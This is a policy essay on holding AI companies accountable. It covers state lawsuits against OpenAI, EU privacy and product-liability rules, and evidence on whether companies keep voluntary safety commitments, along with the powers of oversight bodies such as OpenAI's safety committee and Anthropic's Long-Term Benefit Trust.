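Kentucky brought the first such case over chatbot harm in January 2026, against Character.AI's maker. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit before safety while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Florida is seeking damages, civil penalties and a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, according to State AG Report's *Florida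 AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately, but their complaints share lawyers and long passages of text. Their main allegation is that OpenAI advertised its products, especially to parents, as safer than they were. The states say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

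According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

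All nine cases are at an early stage, but the states have a recent success to copy. Meta settled similar claims about children's safety in August, for $18 billion according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's law on frontier models is $1 million per violation.

### What lawsuits bring into the open

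Court records are normally public in the United States, and a company that wants to keep them secret has to justify it, whereas a regulator that inspects a company may keep what it learns confidential.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the killer's ChatGPT conversations on 3 December 2026, except for parts such as advice on weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the release, citing Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law on stored communications. The judge found that the police had not asked for secrecy, that British Columbia opposed it, and that OpenAI had not shown that the US law covers ChatGPT. If other courts agree with her about the US law, companies will find it harder to withhold chat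 records.

Compelled disclosure also reduces privacy. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The logs were to have identifying details removed, but the people who wrote them were not parties to the dispute and had no say in it.

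### Italy's fine and the Irish office

European regulators used privacy law against ChatGPT within months of its launch. In March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, responded by temporarily banning ChatGPT from processing data about people in Italy.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, had explained its practices poorly, had no age checks and had failed to notify the regulator of the breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine "excessive", according to Deep News' *Italian Court Reverses €15 Million Privacy Fine Against ChatGPT Developer OpenAI*, and challenged it in court.

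The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later it annulled the whole decision because the Garante was no longer the right authority. Under the "one-stop shop" rule in the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, the regulator in the EU country where a company is based takes the lead when the company's use of data crosses borders. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. The Garante opened its formal case on 26 January 2024, and the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Dublin office on 15 February.

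The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed, relying on an opinion by the EU's board of data protection authorities. It held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland because the Garante had not reached a final decision when the Irish office gained recognition. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law.

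On this reasoning, a company can change its regulator mid-case by opening an office in another EU country. This mostly helps companies that launch in Europe before they have an office there, which online AI services can easily do. The annulled fine had been the only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

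But the same article credits the Garante's ban with changing the product. Within weeks, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. Under pressure from Ireland's regulator, Meta delayed training its models on Europeans' public posts by almost a year. So far, privacy law has changed general-purpose AI more through urgent orders and negotiation than through fines.

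### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's 1985 rules on defective products left it unclear whether software was a product. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI, whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it online. National laws must apply the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

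A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut this.
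- A company can be liable for a defect that arises after release, if it comes from the company's own update or from a missing safety update.
- Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury and death.
- A company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability under the directive.

In a European case like the Raines', these rules would help the family with both evidence and causation. The parties may still dispute whether harmful words count as a product defect. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes, and a reader was hurt. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are like the newspaper's advice.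 The family would reply that the defect was in the software's design, not in one sentence it produced.

The rejected job applicant gains almost nothing, because the preamble excludes claims based only on discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people like her. It covered fault-based claims, including those for discrimination, and would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. She must therefore rely on national law and the EU's existing rules against discrimination.

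### What lawsuits miss

Most lawsuits begin when someone is already hurt, and no damages will bring Adam Raine back.

Defenders of the courts reply that judges can act early if someone warns them. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI suspended his account the day before she sued, and that the judge kept it blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. Most future victims, though, can't warn a judge this way because they don't know whom to fear.

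The threat of damages can also make companies careful in advance. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies have changed their practices to prepare for investigations. Publicity and political pressure may have contributed, so it is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused.

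Small harms spread over many people are a more serious problem. Suppose a CV tool puts forward 10% of younger applicants for interview but only 8% of equally qualified older ones. Among 100,000 older applicants, it rejects 92,000, of whom 2,000 would have got an interview if the tool had selected them at the same rate as younger ones. The chance that age bias explains any one rejection is 2,000 in 92,000, or about 2%. That is far below the "more likely than not" standard, even though the tool's bias denied 2,000 people an interview.

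Discrimination law addresses this problem because it often accepts a pattern across a group as evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through systems made by the software company Workday and got none. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday can be liable as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 allowed his age claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The judge has not ruled that the tools discriminate, but the case shows that a claim can proceed against the software company, not only the employer. Such a claim depends on applicants knowing which company screened them.

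Terms of service can block a claim before a judge considers any of this. OpenAI's American terms send most disputes to private arbitration unless a user opts out early, and stop users from suing as a group. But a judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' competition claims into arbitration, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports, though that is weak evidence about injury claims against OpenAI. The terms do not normally bind a state that sues in its own name, or people who never accepted them, such as Suzanne Adams or the job applicant. Children can often cancel their contracts.

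### Should federal law override the states?

Much of this depends on American state law, and the Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI laws. Supporters of the override argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most and slow the country in its competition with China, and that Congress should decide the rules for models used in every state. They also fear that the strictest state would in effect set the rules for all the others.

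States answer that Congress has not passed comparable protections, so overriding state laws would leave people with less protection. Consumer protection and injury law have long been mainly state matters. States can also try different approaches before Congress chooses one.

Congress has so far been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) describes an order the White House drafted that November, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Trump signed an order to that effect in December. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the department has to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law.

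It joined such a case in April 2026, after xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The law would have required companies behind hiring tools to assess and reduce the risk of discrimination. xAI argued that the law was vague and violated free speech by forcing changes to Grok's answers. A magistrate judge paused enforcement on 27 April, two months before the law was to take effect, according to Tech Counsel Tracker's *Law and Technology*.

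Congress has not yet passed an override. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026 would move some rules on developing models to the federal level. Its effect on the victims in this section would depend on its exact wording. An override limited to AI-specific laws would not affect negligence, product liability or consumer protection claims, but a broader one could give OpenAI a new defence in all nine state cases.

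Trump's order also asked for a legislative proposal that would leave states' child safety laws in place. Politics may explain that exception as much as principle does, since eight of the nine attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans.

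## Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The case for voluntary standards depends on companies keeping promises that nobody can enforce, and researchers have begun to check whether they do. Much of the recent evidence concerns companies rewriting their promises before the time comes to keep or break them.

### The promises to the White House

The most detailed check covers the eight promises that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

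The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results table. The table lists full marks for Palantir, while the text lists none.

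A company could score low without having broken a promise. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight promises was about publishing information. For example, a company may protect its model weights well but keep its methods private because publishing them could help thieves. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, because outsiders have to know about a reward to be motivated by it. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on that promise.

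Some high scores overstate how well companies kept their promises. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images, but half of them made no such content and got most of their points automatically. The eight that did make it averaged 84%. Meta earned its point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

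The scores also do not show that the promises changed anything. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices fitted the promises better, in which case some of these companies had to change little to keep them.

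### Does a written code change decisions?

An experiment can separate the effect of a code from the habits of the people who adopt it. McNamara and colleagues asked participants to imagine joining a new company. They told about half of them only that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the others that its culture was based on the ACM's code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They found that the code made no detectable difference to developers' choices.

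Knowing about a related news story did seem to affect students' decisions. One of the study's dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during emissions tests. Nineteen of the 63 students mentioned the scandal, and none of them would have built the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to build it. The researchers could not randomly assign students to know about Volkswagen, so the nineteen may already have been more careful people.

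A sample of 168 could miss a modest effect of the code itself, and several earlier experiments in other fields found that people with a code made fewer unethical choices. The study also has little bearing on company promises, because executives, not individual developers, usually decide whether to release a model.

### How much outsiders can see

Checking whether companies keep their promises requires information, and companies appear to be publishing less of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and OpenAI's by 14.

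The fall is partly because the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025, made several of them stricter and added companies they had never scored before. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% of those approached in 2025.

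The index shows that companies disclose especially little about how people use their models and with what effects. An outsider who does not know how many customers use OpenAI's models for hiring, or how often OpenAI has cut one off, cannot tell whether OpenAI enforces its rule against automated hiring decisions without human review. A low score does not mean that a company broke a promise, because companies never promised to do well on this index.

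Companies may have shared some of the missing information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, notes that providers increasingly share information this way. The review covered 13 providers and drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Private disclosure may be enough for a government, but it does not help job applicants or journalists.

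The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similarly cautious, calling the effectiveness of safety frameworks "uncertain". According to the report, outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are new and no standard outside audit exists. The frameworks also typically lack the numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, so even a well-informed auditor might struggle to say whether a company had stayed within its own limit.

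### How safety frameworks change

Safety frameworks are the most specific voluntary promises in AI, and companies revise them often. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, covering twelve revisions and 710 commitments. The 710 total counts a commitment again each time its company revised the document.

| What happened to the commitment | Number |
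|---|---|
| Stayed essentially the same | about 230 |
| Became stronger | 76 |
| Became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document | 230 |
| Appeared for the first time | 173 |

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in a way that mattered, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved. That share falls to about 48% of all changes if new commitments are included. The study also counts each change equally, whether it concerns a detail of testing or the conditions for releasing a model.

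Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation of a revision would know what had changed. The answer depends on how to treat vague explanations, so there are two rates:

- strict rate = (changes not mentioned + changes mentioned only vaguely) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = changes not mentioned ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company changes ten commitments. Its announcement clearly describes four changes, covers three more with the remark "we have updated our testing requirements", and leaves out the last three. The strict rate counts both the vaguely described and the omitted changes, which gives (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted changes, which gives 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

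Companies made 392 material changes across the eight revisions that came with an explanation. Their explanations left out 118 of these changes and mentioned another 134 only vaguely. The omission rate is 30% on a lenient count, and 64% on a strict count that treats vague mentions as omissions. Neither rate includes xAI's changes, because it published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

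OpenAI and Google DeepMind each changed their policies in ways a reader could miss. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and its twelve-item list of changes did not include this. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. It removed both the doubling threshold and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its levels.

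The lenient figure is more reliable. Zhu used AI models for the first round of coding and for the checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes companies had left out completely, but agreed much less about which descriptions were too vague. The strict rate also drops to 49% if the unit is a section of the document instead of a single commitment.

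The old and new texts behind the "silent" changes were nearly all public, so a patient reader could compare them. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing marked-up copies of most of its revisions. California already requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to explain how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that both should also require a complete list of the changes. That requirement seems easy to meet, since the company knows what it has changed.

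### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 Google was helping the US military analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it that April, and dozens resigned in May (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google decided not to renew the contract, and days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

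In its principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). It also ruled out technology whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of human rights. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, IAPP reports. But CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that he did not specify how anyone would hold Google to them.

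The pledge probably had some effect. In October 2018 Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights, as quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025). This gives human rights a weaker role than before. An employee could previously object that Google had promised not to build a certain surveillance tool, but now Google can build it if it considers its own oversight appropriate.

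Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology that countless organisations build on. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", according to Fortune (2025). In their view, companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. A year later, Google (2026) said the change reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

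The post did not mention the promises Google had dropped from its 2018 principles, including the one that ruled out weapons. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, the closest it came was a commitment to pursue AI responsibly throughout development and deployment.

### Anthropic's unilateral commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and committed to pause if it could not provide the safeguards that a more dangerous model required. Its commitments did not depend on other companies doing the same, although the policy allowed for later revision.

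The policy did constrain Anthropic at first. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that a new model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with leading its staff to develop better filters for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the more demanding safeguards are in the second group. Anthropic will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. It describes the roadmap's contents as public goals "rather than being hard commitments".

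Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade others to act, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
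- One company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. In return for the looser commitments, it promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Its models at the time did not yet require that review.

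Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but conceded that people could easily have thought the commitments were more binding. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping written commitments that a company won't follow. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

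Anthropic explained its reasons far more fully than Google did, but its account was still incomplete. Zhu found 86 material changes in this revision. Anthropic's announcement left out 27 of them and described 31 only vaguely. One of the omitted changes concerned a commitment to keep a list of further abilities that might require stronger safeguards. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

### Can a weaker promise be honest learning?

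Companies wrote the first safety frameworks before anyone had experience using them, so some of the early commitments were bound to be mistaken. A company that finds a test doesn't work should change it. Defenders of voluntary standards can cite this flexibility as an advantage, because a legislature might need years to correct the same mistake.

Learning could also explain why most changes are weakenings, since companies that started with ambitious promises and then found out what was practical would mostly loosen them. But it does not explain why, as Zhu found, companies failed to mention or only vaguely mentioned 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The people who write the announcements may just be proud of what they have added, and Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding the weakenings. Still, a reader who trusts the announcements will think the frameworks are stricter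 than they are.

A company that claims to have learned something should be able to say what it learned. Anthropic could say what it had learned about its tests, but its other two reasons were more about political and competitive conditions that made the old promise harder to keep than about learning. Google's explanation, that AI has become a general-purpose technology, is weaker. It may be a reason to write more detailed rules about surveillance, but it does not show that the old rule was wrong or unworkable.

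Both companies probably avoided breaking their promises. Google withdrew its pledge openly enough for journalists to notice within hours, and Anthropic changed its policy before its models had reached the higher levels. This makes such promises hard to rely on, because a company that has kept all its current promises may have dropped the difficult ones before it could break them.

### Promises about human rights

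Most of this evidence concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and there is much less on human rights promises. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition to concentrate on newer risks, though it notes that safety frameworks focus less on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent.

Some of the White House promises touched on rights. Companies promised to test for a list of risks that included bias and discrimination, but Wang and colleagues found public evidence of tests covering the whole list only for OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven of the sixteen companies reported on their models' risks to society, such as effects on fairness. Companies scored an average of 55% on a broader promise about safety research, privacy and protecting children. That score means little because the promise was so vague that the researchers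 had to decide for themselves what counted as advancing privacy.

Two safety frameworks show that companies could be more specific about discrimination. Nvidia's framework lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" as a risk, and Cohere's covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. If the CV-sorting tool ran on a Cohere model, the applicant's lawyer could point to a published policy that addressed her problem, though she could not enforce it.

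Many large technology companies also have the kind of general human rights policy that Shany criticised. Ranking Digital Rights, a research organisation, has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on their policies and practices concerning users' rights. In 2022 it ranked 14 large digital platforms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and gave none of them a passing grade. The rankings rely mainly on what companies disclose, so they share the main weakness of the study by Wang and colleagues.

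Rankings can still be useful to campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen that drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups. It found that the 2018 ranking gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. Such information can help campaigners put pressure on companies that break their promises, even when there is no legal penalty.

Meta's experience in India shows why disclosure alone is not enough. The company commissioned an independent assessment of its effect on human rights there, as the UN Guiding Principles would recommend. In 2022 it published only a summary, although rights groups had asked for the full text. Outsiders could confirm that the assessment had taken place, but not whether Meta had acted on the worst findings.

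### Evidence that would settle the question

An independent auditor with access to internal records could check whether companies keep their promises much better than researchers who search company websites. To test OpenAI's rule on hiring, the auditor could draw a random sample of customers that use its models to rank applicants, count how many let the model decide without human review, and check what OpenAI did about them. Publishing the result would show whether OpenAI enforces its rule. If it showed little enforcement, OpenAI could no longer reply that the evidence exists but is confidential.

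The auditor would also need to record each promise as it was worded on the day the company made it. If the company later weakened a promise, the audit would report that separately from whether the company kept it. Wang and colleagues suggest that, as a simpler first step, companies report on each promise six months after making it. These reports would work best if governments wrote the promises precisely enough that a company could clearly fail to keep them.

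To find out whether promises change behaviour, researchers would have to compare companies that made a promise with similar companies that did not, before and after the promise was made. The most informative cases would be those where keeping the promise meant delaying a model or losing a customer. The external auditors in the White House Accord could collect some of this evidence, but the public will learn whether companies keep their promises only if the auditors can publish their findings.

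## Can an oversight body stop a deployment?

An audit that finds a model dangerous or discriminatory protects people only if someone then holds the model back. Of the oversight bodies that work inside or alongside AI developers, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to do that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has weaker, mostly indirect power, and Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company only on individual posts. None of them is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has legal powers that these bodies lack.

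| Body | Who appoints and dismisses members | Who pays | What it can see | Can it block a model? | Does it publish findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics council (2019) | Google | Google | What Google chose to show | No | Google promised a summary |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI | Safety and development work | Yes | No, its proceedings are confidential |
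| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees elect their successors | Unclear, but trustees should have no financial stake | Risk reports and regular briefings | In one special case, otherwise only through directors | Not routinely |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees of a separate trust | Meta, through that trust | Case files and Meta's answers | No, only single posts | Yes |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | No | Some test results |
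| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company hires its own | The company | Not yet specified | No power announced | No duty announced |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | The UN | Research, with no right to inspect companies | No | Yes, every year |

### Google's nine-day council

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to a council that would meet four times that year and advise the company on applying its AI principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. One of the other members withdrew. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

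Google's advisory council never gave any advice, so its failure is little evidence of whether outside advice works. It does show how weak a body is when the company can abolish it as soon as it becomes embarrassing. Google's employees had no formal say over the council, but they influenced the company more that week than its official advisers did.

### OpenAI's board before and after 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the business it later set up. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to anyone who wanted to leave, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

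The directors had all the formal power they needed, but they could not use it without losing most of the staff. Many of those employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dispute was not about releasing a model, however, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

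The board was also badly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, when it was too late to veto it.

The dismissal set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that OpenAI at first wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected to parts of the plan and negotiated for more than a year. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

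Four of the conditions bear on whether anyone can stop a release:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests, under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025).
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can review how OpenAI develops its technology and can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
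- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board. One of them had to be the committee's chair, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.
- The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its powers over the company. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* adds that both officials reserved the right to go to court.

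The right to go to court is probably the biggest improvement on 2023. If OpenAI tried to strip the committee of its veto, two public officials who neither work for OpenAI nor own its shares could defend the veto in court.

Campaigners disagreed about how much this mattered. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain, a group that had fought the original plan, counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement", though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

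It is hard to prove Weissman wrong. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the four-member committee when the restructuring took effect, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had added safeguards. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Perhaps OpenAI has never proposed a release that the committee thought unsafe, or perhaps the committee has been too timid, but outsiders cannot tell.

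The nonprofit also owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so holding back a profitable model would reduce its own wealth. The committee's mandate is "safety and security". Its members could decide that a model that marks down older job applicants is unsafe, but they could just as easily decide that the problem falls outside their mandate.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

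Anthropic's Trust works mainly through the company's board. The Trust holds a special class of stock that has no financial value but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic designed this arrangement to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. To stop a release, the trustees would normally have to persuade or replace those four directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive.

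A single vacancy can leave the Trust's directors without a board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reconstructs who held each seat in early October 2026, when one of the Trust's four had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The chief executive could normally break a tie, so for several months the Trust's directors could not have outvoted him even if they had all agreed.

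The Trust was also one member short. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees that month: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth place had opened in August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

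All four are accomplished, but none is a human rights lawyer or made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees have little direct say over a particular model. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to deploy. They tell the Trust about the decision afterwards. The Trust receives regular briefings, can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic added those powers in April 2026.

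The trustees have a veto in one situation. If Anthropic concluded that AI systems like its own were creating a high level of risk across the industry, but wanted to go ahead largely because its own model would add little to that risk, both the board and the Trust would have to approve the risk report. The veto is well placed, since a company under commercial pressure will find "our rivals are doing it anyway" the most tempting argument. But the board need only consult the Trust before changing the policy. The policy also covers only catastrophic risks, so a biased hiring tool would never reach the trustees this way.

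Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, disclosed that a company formed by Anthropic's seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore cannot vote to put profit first, which is what supporters of the structure wanted. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

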